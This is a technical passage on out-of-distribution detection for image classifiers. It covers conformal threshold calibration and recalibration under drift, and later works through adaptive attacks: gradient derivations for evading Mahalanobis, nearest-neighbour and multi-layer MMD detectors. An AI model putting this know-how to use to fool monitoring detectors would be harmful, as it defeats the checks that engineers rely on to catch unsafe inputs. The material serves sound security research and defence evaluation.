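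An error of this size is consistent with Maciejewski and colleagues' finding that new inputs lie further from a fitted Gaussian than the inputs used to fit it. For a class with 5,000 training images and 512 features that follow a Gaussian distribution, a threshold set to flag only 5% of the training images would flag more than half of the new images from the same class.

The remedy is a calibration set, meaning in-distribution inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the detector.

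### Conformal p-values

Conformal inference is a family of statistical methods that turn any score into a decision with a guaranteed error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) work out the version for outliers in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With $n$ calibration inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

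The numerator is the new input's rank when all $n+1$ scores are sorted from largest to smallest. A small p-value means few calibration inputs scored as high as $x$. The detector flags $x$ if $p(x)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target false alarm rate.

Suppose there are 19 calibration inputs and the target false alarm rate is 5%. The p-value can be as low as 5% only if the new input has the largest score of all 20. An in-distribution input is as likely as any of the other 19 to have the largest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. In general, an in-distribution input is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so the probability of a p-value at or below $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target, an input is flagged if it scores above the 50th-largest calibration score. With fewer than 19 calibration inputs, the p-value can never be as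 low as 5%, so no input is flagged at that target.

The argument requires the calibration inputs and the new in-distribution input to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Training images and new images usually aren't, because the network has fitted the training images more closely. The engineer must also choose the score before looking at the calibration set. The argument does not require Gaussian features, an accurate classifier or a good score.

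This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed OOD inputs. Random scores also satisfy it, and they flag 5% of both in-distribution and OOD inputs. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that nobody can guarantee a detection rate without prior information about the possible OOD inputs.

The guarantee also does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. It limits only false alarms, and evasion attacks cause misses. An attacker can also perturb in-distribution inputs to force false alarms. The perturbed inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so the false alarm rate on them can reach 100%. The refinements that follow have the same two gaps.

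### The rate for one particular calibration set

The probability in this guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. An engineer has only one calibration set, and if its scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the detector uses it.

When the scores are continuous, we can calculate exactly how much the true false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. For each calibration input, consider the share of in-distribution inputs that score higher. These shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the true false alarm rate is the 50th-smallest share, which follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution with a mean of 5.0% and a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. The true rate lies between 3.9% and 6.2% for about nine in ten calibration sets, and it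 exceeds the target for nearly half of all sets.

In general the distribution is $\text{Beta}(\ell,\,n+1-\ell)$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. For a 5% target:

| Calibration inputs | Distribution of the true rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Beta(5, 96) | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | Beta(50, 951) | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | Beta(500, 9501) | 0.2 points |

The standard deviation of the actual false alarm rate, as a fraction of the target rate $\alpha$, is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ with $n$ calibration inputs, so low targets need much more data. Keeping the standard deviation to a tenth of a 0.1% target takes about 100,000 calibration inputs.

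In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the formula on real images. They treated images of house numbers as in-distribution and split about 530,000 extra ones into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they chose a threshold to target a false alarm rate of 10%, then measured the actual rate on all the other images. The 53 rates varied around 10% very nearly as the Beta distribution predicts.

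An engineer who wants a guarantee for the calibration set at hand can use a stricter threshold. For a single target rate, the Beta distribution is enough to find that threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, using the 39th-largest score instead of the 50th keeps the true false alarm rate below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets. The average false alarm rate is then 3.9%, and the detector misses some OOD inputs that the looser threshold would have caught.

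An engineer who compares several thresholds on the same calibration set may pick one that looks good by luck. Bates and colleagues give a correction that holds for all thresholds at once. They choose bounds $b_1\le\dots\le b_n$ such that, with probability $1-\delta$, the smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers is at most $b_1$, the second-smallest is at most $b_2$, and so on. They then replace a p-value of $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$.

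With 1,000 calibration inputs and $\delta=10\%$, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. No corrected p-value can be lower, so this calibration set can't support a target false alarm rate of 0.1%. Bates and colleagues designed the bounds to be tight for small p-values because those determine which inputs the detector flags. A more familiar bound, which adds the same amount to every p-value, raises small ones far more.

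Benchmark results are also estimates from a limited number of in-distribution images. Novello and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to AUROC in OpenOOD, so that with 99% confidence the calculation does not understate the false alarm rates. The correction typically lowered AUROC by one to two points. On CIFAR-10 with near OOD inputs, KNN fell from 90.7% to 89.7% and ViM from 88.5% to 87.4%. Most methods lose a similar amount, so the correction is more a reason to doubt the last decimal place of a reported AUROC than to change the ranking of methods.

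### Combining several scores

When you run a separate detector on each of several layers, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did, the false alarms can add up. Summing the scores instead can hide an OOD input that scores high on one layer and low on another.

Magesh and colleagues compute a conformal p-value for each of $K$ scores and sort them from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(K)}$. Their detector flags the input if, for any $i$,

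$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{\alpha\, i}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K}1/j}$$

Scores from the same input usually depend on one another, and the sum $\sum 1/j$ keeps the rule valid however strong that dependence is. The factor $1+\epsilon$ leaves room for an unlucky calibration set. A smaller $\epsilon$ makes the detector more sensitive but requires more calibration data. If the calibration set is large enough, the detector calibrated on it has a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, with probability $1-\delta$.

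For four scores, a 5% target and $\epsilon=1$, the detector flags an input in any of these cases:

- one p-value is at most 0.3%
- two are at most 0.6%
- three are at most 0.9%
- all four are at most 1.2%

A simpler rule divides the 5% equally among the four scores. With the same safety factor, it flags an input if any p-value is at most 0.625%. It catches more OOD inputs that stand out on only one or two scores, while the rule of Magesh and colleagues catches more when three or four scores are moderately unusual.

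They tested the method with a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. It combined 11 scores: Mahalanobis distances from five layers, GRAM scores from five layers and the energy score. Over four OOD datasets, these were the detection rates at a 10% false alarm rate:

| Detector | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2% | 81.2% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 82.8% | 91.0% |
| GRAM, summed over layers | 92.3% | 96.0% |
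| All 11 scores combined | 97.0% | 98.0% |

The worst case improved most, which matters when the kind of OOD input isn't known in advance. The fourth layer was more useful for house numbers, and the second, third and fifth for the other three datasets. All four OOD datasets clearly differ from CIFAR-10, so the results provide little evidence about near OOD inputs. The 5,000 calibration images came from the CIFAR-10 training set. If the network had trained on them, they were not strictly exchangeable with new images, although the measured false alarm rates stayed within the bound.

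### Limiting the share of false flags

A fixed false alarm rate does not control what fraction of the flags are wrong, which was the problem in the opening example. If inputs arrive in batches, an engineer can control that fraction with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses. For a batch of $m$ inputs, it finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $i\alpha/m$, and flags the $i$ inputs with the smallest p-values. The threshold becomes stricter when few inputs in the batch look unusual.

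The standard proof assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because every input in the batch is compared with the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the expected share of flags that are false, averaged over calibration sets, at or below $\alpha$.

Other standard methods are less reliable at keeping the false alarm rate where it was set. Fisher's test combines all the p-values in a batch to decide whether it contains any OOD inputs. For a large batch with three times as many inputs as the calibration set, a test set to a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of 20.5%.

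The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the share of flags that are false by flagging fewer inputs. In the opening example, with that limit set at 10%, it would flag about 17 of the million inputs, and about 15 of those would be among the 1,000 OOD inputs. Even that would take a calibration set of nearly 600,000 inputs, because a conformal p-value can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the size of the calibration set. To catch a useful number of rare OOD inputs with few false flags, the engineer needs a score that better separates OOD from in-distribution inputs.

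### When in-distribution inputs change

A calibrated threshold can go out of date. When a hospital replaces its X-ray machine or a camera's lens gets dirty, the scores of ordinary inputs change. Those inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even a small change can double the false alarm rate. If in-distribution scores follow a Gaussian and their average rises by 0.44 standard deviations, a 10% rate becomes 20%.

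*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, preprint, July 2026) measured false alarm rates for thresholds on the KNN distance across 96 combinations of encoder, training data and OOD data, including images, text and scanned documents. With a 10% target, thresholds set on training data gave an average false alarm rate of 19.4%, while thresholds set on held-out in-distribution data gave 10.0%.

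The gap that the preprint calls drift is between training data and test data from the same benchmarks. Part of it is probably the fitting-data error that a proper calibration set avoids, so the 19.4% is weak evidence about how quickly thresholds go out of date in use. The measurements do show that the change to look for is in the variance of the features more than in their averages. The features of new inputs varied more in each direction than those of the training data, and recentering them closed none of the gap. Correcting both average and variance closed about 75% of it when the correction used the true values, but only 38% when they had to be estimated from the incoming inputs.

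### Recalibrating without labels

The obvious cure for drift is to set a new threshold on recent inputs. Without labels, though, nobody knows which of those inputs are OOD, and any that are will distort the threshold. Balachandran proposes a correction for this. Suppose a share $\pi$ of recent inputs is OOD. For any threshold $\lambda$, the share of all recent inputs above it is

$$P_{\text{all}}(s>\lambda)=(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}}(s>\lambda)+\pi\,P_{\text{out}}(s>\lambda)$$

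The last term can't be negative, so the false alarm rate satisfies

$$P_{\text{in}}(s>\lambda)\;\le\;\frac{P_{\text{all}}(s>\lambda)}{1-\pi}$$

A threshold that flags at most $\alpha(1-\pi)$ of all recent inputs keeps the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, whatever the OOD inputs look like. With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\pi=5\%$, the detector may flag at most 9.5% of the inputs.

The method estimates $\pi$ from conformal p-values computed against the old calibration data. Without drift, half of the in-distribution inputs should have p-values above 0.5, and OOD inputs rarely should. If only 45% of recent inputs have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is $1-0.45/0.5=10\%$. Drift that raises in-distribution scores lowers their p-values, so the method overestimates $\pi$. This error is conservative because a larger $\pi$ means fewer flags.

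The estimate can be too low if many OOD inputs look ordinary and drift does not make up for them. An engineer can't tell from unlabelled data whether this has happened, but can set a fixed upper limit on $\pi$ instead of relying on the estimate. The inequality also shows that underestimating $\pi$ does little harm when OOD inputs are rare. Even if the method used $\pi=0$ when the true value was 10%, the false alarm rate could not exceed $10\%/0.9=11.1\%$, apart from sampling error.

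Sampling error is the more serious drawback. The method subtracts a safety margin of about $\sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)/(2n)}$ from the share it may flag, where $n$ is the number of recent inputs and $\eta$ is a chosen risk of failure. With 4,000 inputs and $\eta=5\%$, the margin is about 2.2 percentage points, which is tolerable for a 10% target. For a 1% target, the method would need more than 18,000 recent inputs before it could flag anything. The certificate also assumes that the recent inputs are independent, but in practice OOD inputs often come in bursts.

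Balachandran tested the method in 1,695 runs where the old threshold gave at least 12% false alarms and at most 10% of the inputs were OOD. The new threshold kept the false alarm rate below the 10% target in every run, including those with bursts, and the rate averaged 4.2%. It retained a median of 67% of the detections made with a threshold set on labelled data. A repeat with new random seeds averaged 4.3% false alarms and retained a median of 63% of the detections, but it used the same datasets and encoders. Balachandran is the sole author and planned to release the code only once a journal accepted the paper, so these figures need independent confirmation.

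### Why some detections must be lost

Part of this loss is unavoidable, because harmless drift and a stream contaminated with OOD inputs can look exactly the same. Balachandran proves this by constructing two cases that start from the same distribution of in-distribution scores.

In the contaminated case, the in-distribution scores have not changed, but 5% of the inputs are OOD, and their scores have the same distribution as the top 10% of in-distribution scores. Among 1,000 inputs, 950 are in-distribution, and 95 of these have scores in that top range. All 50 OOD inputs do too, for a total of 145.

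In the drift case, there are no OOD inputs. The in-distribution scores have changed, so that 145 of every 1,000 now fall in the same range, with the same distribution, as in the other case. The unlabelled scores are statistically identical in the two cases, so a method without labels has to choose its threshold in the same way for both.

With a 10% target, the detector can flag at most 100 of every 1,000 inputs in the drift case, because every flag there is false. The threshold that flags 100 inputs in that case also flags 100 of the 145 inputs in the top range in the contaminated case. OOD and in-distribution scores have the same distribution within that range, so the detector flags the same share of each, $100/145=69\%$. With labels, the engineer could have kept the old threshold and caught all 50 OOD inputs at a 10% false alarm rate.

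For a target $\alpha$ and an OOD share $\pi$, the ceiling on the detection rate in the contaminated case is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With $\alpha=10\%$, it depends on the share of OOD inputs as follows:

| OOD share | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91.7% |
| 5% | 69.0% |
| 10% | 52.6% |

The ceiling applies to OOD inputs whose scores resemble those of the most unusual in-distribution inputs. OOD inputs with scores far above that range are easier to separate, and a method may detect more of them without exceeding the false alarm limit. The 67% that the method retained in the tests is close to the 69% in the table, but this does not prove that the method is near the best possible. Balachandran makes the same point and attributes part of the loss to the safety margins.

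Labelling recent inputs removes the ambiguity. If someone checks a random sample of them and keeps 1,000 that are in-distribution, these form a new calibration set, and the actual false alarm rate again follows Beta(50, 951) for a 5% target. The sample must include inputs the detector flagged as well as those it accepted, because a sample of only accepted inputs would lack the highest in-distribution scores and make the new threshold too low.

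## Attacks that change the input

A calibrated threshold doesn't protect against inputs designed to get past it. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with two attacks on a system that reads traffic signs. In the first, an evasion attack, someone slightly alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a stop sign. The second forces a false alarm by altering a real stop sign so that the detector flags it and the vehicle doesn't stop.

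### The attacker's objectives

In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that lowers the distance score most without exceeding the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ s(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon$$

To force a false alarm, the attacker maximises the same score under the same constraint. In both cases, the altered pixels must stay within the valid range. The attacker only has to move the score across the threshold, not find the exact optimum.

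Many attackers also want the classifier to output a particular label $t$. If $p_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to this label, the joint objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\log p_t(x+\delta)+\beta\,s(x+\delta)$$

under the same constraint. With $\beta=0$ this is an oblivious attack on the classifier. A very large $\beta$ puts so much emphasis on the distance that the attack may lose the label. The two terms don't have to conflict, though. Assigning images to the class with the nearest average is about as accurate as the softmax, so moving the features towards the average of class $t$ should usually help with the label too.

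### The gradient of the Mahalanobis distance

To run projected gradient descent on the detector, the attacker needs to know how the score responds to each pixel. Let $\mu_c$ be the nearest class average and $u=h(x)-\mu_c$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that records how fast each feature changes with each pixel, so a small change $\delta$ moves the features by about $J\delta$. The new score is then approximately

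$$(u+J\delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(u+J\delta)=s(x)+2u^\top\Sigma^{-1}J\delta+(J\delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}J\delta$$

The last term is quadratic in $\delta$ and becomes negligible for small changes. The middle term gives the gradient:

$$\nabla_x s(x)=2\,J^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Backpropagation computes this product in one backward pass, without computing $J$ itself. If another class average becomes the nearest during the attack, the attacker switches to it.

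The inverse covariance makes the gradient steep in directions where the training features vary little. In the earlier two-class example, points A at (3, 0) and B at (0, 3) are both 3 units from the class average at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first feature and 0.25 along the second. Moving B half a unit towards the average lowers its squared distance from 36 to 25, while the same move lowers A's only from 2.25 to 1.56. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that low-variance directions contributed most to detecting house numbers. An attacker also gains most from those directions, if small pixel changes can move the features along them.

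### Why tiny changes are enough

Let $g$ be the gradient. For small changes, the score shifts by about $\sum_j g_j\delta_j$. No term in this sum can exceed $\varepsilon|g_j|$, so the largest possible shift is

$$\varepsilon\sum_j|g_j|$$

The fast gradient sign method shifts the score in a single step. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the gradients have an average absolute size of 1 and each value can change by up to 1/255, one step shifts the score by about 590.

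A change of 1/255 is one brightness level in an 8-bit image, too small for a person to notice. The attack works because all 150,528 changes push the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel. If every gradient has size 1, adding or subtracting 1/255 at random typically shifts the score by $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255\approx1.5$. A detector that is robust to random noise can therefore still be easy to attack.

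The shift also depends on image size. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, one step with the same average gradient shifts the score by only 12. These estimates hold only close to the original image, so most attacks use projected gradient descent instead of a single step.

### A test by the detector's designers

In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Lee and colleagues tried to fool their own detector. They optimised an image to minimise its squared Mahalanobis distance, $\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$, to the average of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. One version used only the last hidden layer, and another used the end of every residual block.

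The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The Mahalanobis detector still distinguished them from CIFAR-10 test images, and did so better than the softmax baseline, ODIN and a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. Lee and colleagues concluded that their method was robust to these attacks.

This result is surprising because the attack minimises the distance, and an image with a small enough distance score passes the detector by definition. The explanation may be that the attack and the detector used different scores. The attack's objective, as printed, leaves out the detector's input pre-processing and its layer weights. Lee and colleagues say that pre-processing was very useful for detecting the noise images.

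There is a plausible reason for that. Pre-processing takes one small step to lower the distance, and the distance usually falls more for in-distribution images than for others. If an image is already at a minimum of the distance, the step can't lower it further and, because its size is fixed, may even raise it. Pre-processing would then expose the image because the attacker had optimised the distance without it. An attacker who included the step in the objective might avoid this, but Lee and colleagues report no such test.

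The appendix also gives no perturbation budget and doesn't test attacks on real OOD photographs or attacks that force false alarms. An attacker who starts from a photograph of a house number may need to change it only slightly. The experiment shows that one way of generating noise images failed, which is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

### Attacking the full score

Chen and colleagues attacked the layer-weighted Mahalanobis detector two years later. The detector uses logistic regression to combine its layer scores into a probability $p(x)$ that the image is in-distribution. The attack pushes $p$ towards 1 for an OOD image by increasing $-\log(1-p)$, and towards 0 for an in-distribution image by increasing $-\log p$. It starts from a random change within the budget and takes ten steps of projected gradient descent.

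The test used densely connected convolutional networks (DenseNets) and a budget of 1/255. These are averages over six OOD datasets:

| Training set | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 1.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.0% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.8% | 95.8% | 70.9% | 17.9% |

The attack pushed the AUROC below chance on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell to 5.9% with a budget of 2/255 and to about 1% with a budget of 4/255.

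The attack altered both the in-distribution and the OOD images, so these figures include both false alarms and missed detections caused by the attack. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variances and the attack shifts both groups by the same amount, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 would have been about 65% instead of 32.5% had only the OOD images been attacked.

The combination also explains how the traffic-sign detector could miss every OOD image and still have an AUROC of 70.5%. The miss rate is measured at a threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution images, including those that the attack has pushed to very high scores. A deployed system would keep the threshold that the engineer had set on clean images, so fewer attacked OOD images would go undetected, but more of the attacked traffic signs would raise false alarms.

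Chen and colleagues tuned the pre-processing step for the detector but left it out of the gradient computation, so an attack that included it might do more damage. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector held up somewhat better than ODIN, which fell to 28.5%, and the softmax baseline, which fell to 10.3%. None of the three would be usable at that level. (The paper also proposes a defence based on training with attacked images.)

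### Large pretrained networks

Those networks were small and trained from scratch. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested whether a much better encoder would resist the attack. He used ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on a much bigger dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With the Mahalanobis distance, this model separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 98.0%.

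In one example, an in-distribution picture of a crab had a squared distance of about 1,000. This is close to the average for the training images, which exactly equals the number of features, 1,024 for this network. Gradient sign steps of 0.0001 per pixel value raised the crab's squared distance to about 2,800, which is typical of an OOD image. The opposite attack lowered the squared distance of a CIFAR-10 airplane from about 2,800 to 600, below the in-distribution average.

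Fort then attacked 128 OOD images and left the in-distribution images unchanged. These are AUROC values for the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances, before the attack and once the largest pixel change had reached 1/255. All the rows use CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, except for the last:

| Network and attack | Plain, before | Plain, after | Relative, before | Relative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
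| ViT-L/16, images enlarged to 384 × 384 | 98.0% | 41.3% | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| The same, but attacked before enlarging | 98.0% | 93.1% | 97.1% | 90.1% |
| ViT-L/16, images enlarged to 224 × 224 | 97.7% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 69.8% |
| Hybrid of ResNet-50 and ViT-L/32, 224 × 224 | 97.0% | 54.9% | 97.1% | 68.5% |
| Average score of the two 224 × 224 networks | 97.9% | 68.7% | 97.7% | 78.6% |
| ViT-L/16, 384 × 384, against house numbers | 99.4% | 34.5% | 97.2% | 43.2% |

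The softmax baseline did worse than either distance on the 384 × 384 images, falling from 94.3% to 27.5%. A detector based on CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, fell from 94.7% to below 10%.

The factor in the second row makes the largest difference. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so Fort enlarged them for the transformer. In the main test, the attacker changes the enlarged image and controls 442,368 values. An attacker who has to submit the original small image controls only 3,072. Interpolation smooths this attacker's changes when the image is enlarged, which rules out most of the changes possible in the main test. The AUROC after this weaker attack was 93.1%, though Fort tested it on only 32 images. The low figure of 41.3% is more relevant to a system that receives high-resolution photographs directly.

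Averaging the scores of two networks also made the attack less effective. A pixel change that lowers one network's score may raise the other's. If the two gradients at a pixel are +1 and −1, the average gradient is zero, and the attacker gains nothing by changing that pixel. The largest one-step shift in the average score can't exceed the average of the two networks' largest shifts.

The relative distance probably helped for a similar reason. It leaves out the directions that don't separate the classes, which removes the steep gradient at B in the two-class example. That can't be the whole explanation, because under the Gaussian model the softmax depends on the same combinations of features, yet the softmax baseline was easier to attack. The advantage also shrank to about nine points against house numbers, and on the small images the plain distance did slightly better.

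Fort describes ensembles and the relative distance as partial remedies and expects safety-critical systems to need stronger ones. The gains from these remedies may also be smaller against a better attack. He ran 30 steps of 0.0003 and recorded the score when the change reached 1/255, which takes at least 13 steps. An attack designed for that limit could use all its steps to find the worst image within it.

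### Unrecognisable images that keep their label

The attacks so far leave the image looking the same to a person. A July 2026 preprint by Borji studies the reverse case. The attack changes a correctly classified image by at least a given Euclidean distance while keeping the classifier's label the same. At a distance of about 12, CIFAR-10 images look like coloured noise. In a pilot with five participants, people recognised only 9% of these images, while the network still classified all of them correctly.

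A detector should flag an image whose content is gone. The softmax baseline and the energy score flagged none of these images with an 18-layer residual network. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them, with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate on held-out images.

Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack, using the joint objective with the original label as $t$. The weight $\beta$ had these effects:

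| Weight $\beta$ | Images that kept their label | Flagged by the attacked detector | Flagged by a detector fitted on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

A very small weight was enough to defeat the detector without losing the label, and the images changed by the same length as before. The attack started to fail only at much larger weights, because it lost the label. Small weights also worked against an adversarially trained network, which had learned to resist ordinary small perturbations.

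The attack may succeed partly because the detector uses far fewer numbers than the attacker controls. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the last hidden layer has 512 features. For small changes, at least 2,560 independent directions in pixel space therefore leave those features unchanged. The attacker can use these directions to alter the picture without altering the distance. This argument fits the result, but it ignores the limits on pixel values and doesn't guarantee that these directions are enough to make a particular picture unrecognisable.

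Borji tested adaptive attacks only on CIFAR-10, so the 0% result is limited to that dataset. The tests on ten ImageNet classes used only attacks that ignored the detector. Because the perturbations were large and visible, we also can't tell from the experiment how small a change would have evaded the detector. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance was weaker from the start, flagging 43% of the images before the attacker took it into account and none afterwards.

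### Nearest-neighbour distances

An attacker can follow gradients against a nearest-neighbour detector, although it looks harder to attack because it has no single formula for the training data. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour changes continuously as the features move, even when the identity of that neighbour changes abruptly, which would make a class vote among the neighbours jump. When two stored images swap places in the ranking, they are equally far away, so only the slope of the score changes abruptly. Between swaps, the score is a Euclidean distance with an ordinary gradient. The attacker can therefore find the current $k$-th neighbour, take a small step towards it and search again.

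An attacker who has the store can also avoid the changing neighbours altogether. Pick a stored vector $z_j$ in a dense region, and let $r_j$ be the radius of the smallest ball around $z_j$ that contains $k$ stored vectors, including $z_j$ itself. By the triangle inequality, all $k$ vectors lie within $\|z-z_j\|+r_j$ of the attacked input's features $z$, so

$$s(x)\le\|z-z_j\|+r_j$$

The attacker then minimises the distance to this one target, a function that is smooth except at the target itself. In the earlier one-feature example, the stored values are 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and their negatives. The nearest stored values to an OOD input at 0 are 2.8 and −2.8, followed by 2.9 and −2.9, so its score with $k=3$ is 2.9. Suppose the attacker chooses 3.0 as the target. Three stored values lie within 0.1 of it, so $r_j=0.1$. Moving the input's feature to 2.5 puts it 0.5 from the target, which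 guarantees a score of at most $0.5+0.1=0.6$. The actual score is 0.5.

This shows that the nearest-neighbour score offers no special protection against gradient-based attacks, but it does not establish how much the attack must change a real image. That depends on how sensitive the features are to changes in the pixels.

Borji also tested a nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine similarity, which flagged none of the unrecognisable images. It had already missed all of them when the attack wasn't designed to avoid detection, so the failure wasn't due to evasion. The images' features pointed in nearly the same direction as those of training images, and cosine similarity measures only direction. The Mahalanobis distance detected the images because it also uses feature length and gives extra weight to low-variance directions. Normalising the features improves detection on many ordinary OOD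 sets, but here it removed or weakened evidence needed for detection.

### Inspecting every layer

An attack on the final features can leave traces elsewhere in the network. When Borji attacked the distance at the last hidden layer, a Mahalanobis detector at an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images. But adding the earlier layer's distance to the attack's objective reduced the detection rate to 0% at both layers, and all the images kept their label.

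Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) studied this in more detail in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, with their statistical indistinguishability attack. They started with detectors that examine a whole set of images at once, which gives the defender more information than one image does. Such a detector compares the features of the suspect set with those of natural images and tests whether both could come from the same distribution.

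A common measure for this comparison is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity $k(a,b)$ that is 1 when two images have identical features and falls towards 0 as the features move apart. Let $n$ and $n'$ be random natural images, and $a$ and $a'$ random attacked ones. The squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(n,n')+\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(n,a)$$

This measure is zero when the two feature distributions are the same, and large when images resemble others in their own set more than they resemble images in the other set. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it is differentiable, so the attacker can add it to the objective.

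The attack alters a batch of 250 images together. Its objective is the classifier's error on the attacker's chosen labels plus $\gamma$ times the discrepancy from natural images, where $\gamma$ is a weight. The tests used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and allowed the attack 200 steps and a change of at most 0.03 to each pixel value.

SAMMD, a recent detector that compares features at the last hidden layer, caught standard attacks that targeted only the classifier every time with sets of 30 to 50 images. When Kaya and colleagues also minimised the discrepancy at that layer, SAMMD caught only 1% of sets of 100 images, but detectors at most earlier layers still caught between 80% and 100% of them. When the attack targeted the fifth layer alone, detection fell to 3% there but was still 100% at the fourteenth.

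The attackers then added up the discrepancies from all the layers and minimised the sum. The detection rate for sets of 100 images fell to between 0% and 3% at every layer, and 97% of the images still got the attacker's label. Since the test has a false alarm rate of 5%, it flagged these sets no more often than it would flag sets of natural images. Inspecting more layers failed because every layer's features depend on the same pixels, and the attacker can include every layer in the same objective.

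The extra terms do limit the attack somewhat. Kaya and colleagues report this trade-off for SAMMD with sets of 300 images:

| Weight $\gamma$ on the discrepancy | Images given the attacker's label | Sets detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

The detectors became useful again only when they could examine more than 1,000 attacked images together, which isn't possible for a system that has to decide about one image at a time.

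The same attack also reduced five published detectors of adversarial examples to nearly chance level, without being adapted to them. Three of these detectors had been tested against adaptive attacks and claimed to be secure. Kaya and colleagues also applied the attack to OOD images, and the OOD detector they tested could no longer tell these from in-distribution images.

### Results against attacks that ignore the detector

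Many papers report that a detector resists attacks without testing attacks aimed at the detector. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examines 16 post-hoc detectors, including KNN, ViM, NNGuide and both Mahalanobis distances, but tests only oblivious attacks, which do not take the detector into account. The last level of its proposed roadmap is defence against adaptive attacks, which it includes for completeness and not as the ultimate goal for OOD detectors.

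Even in this easier setting, their overview rates none of the 16 as fully robust and only two, the plain and relative Mahalanobis distances, as partly robust. Fort defeated the plain distance and badly weakened the relative one by attacking them directly. The rating therefore can't predict how these scores hold up under an adaptive attack.

The size of the perturbation also affects how well a detector catches oblivious attacks. Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 95.8% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the largest pixel change in their test averaged 0.08, about 20 brightness levels, and they had trained the detector's layer weights on examples of the same attack. When Chen and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of one brightness level, the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 7.1% of the attacked images, barely more than the 5% of unaltered images it would flag.

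The two papers disagree about whether this is a failure. Lee and colleagues count an image altered to fool the classifier as abnormal, so the detector should flag it. Chen and colleagues argue that a picture of a cat with invisible changes is still a picture of a cat and should count as in-distribution. In their view, flagging it is a false alarm, and the classifier needs fixing instead. Lorenz and colleagues extend the definition to include the parts of the image that the classifier relies on, which an attack can shift even when the picture looks the same. A detection rate for adversarial examples is hard to interpret unless the paper states which definition it uses.

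By contrast, an OOD image altered to evade the detector is unambiguously still OOD. If a traffic-sign classifier's detector accepts an altered picture of a mailbox, that is a miss under any of the three definitions.

### Attackers without full access

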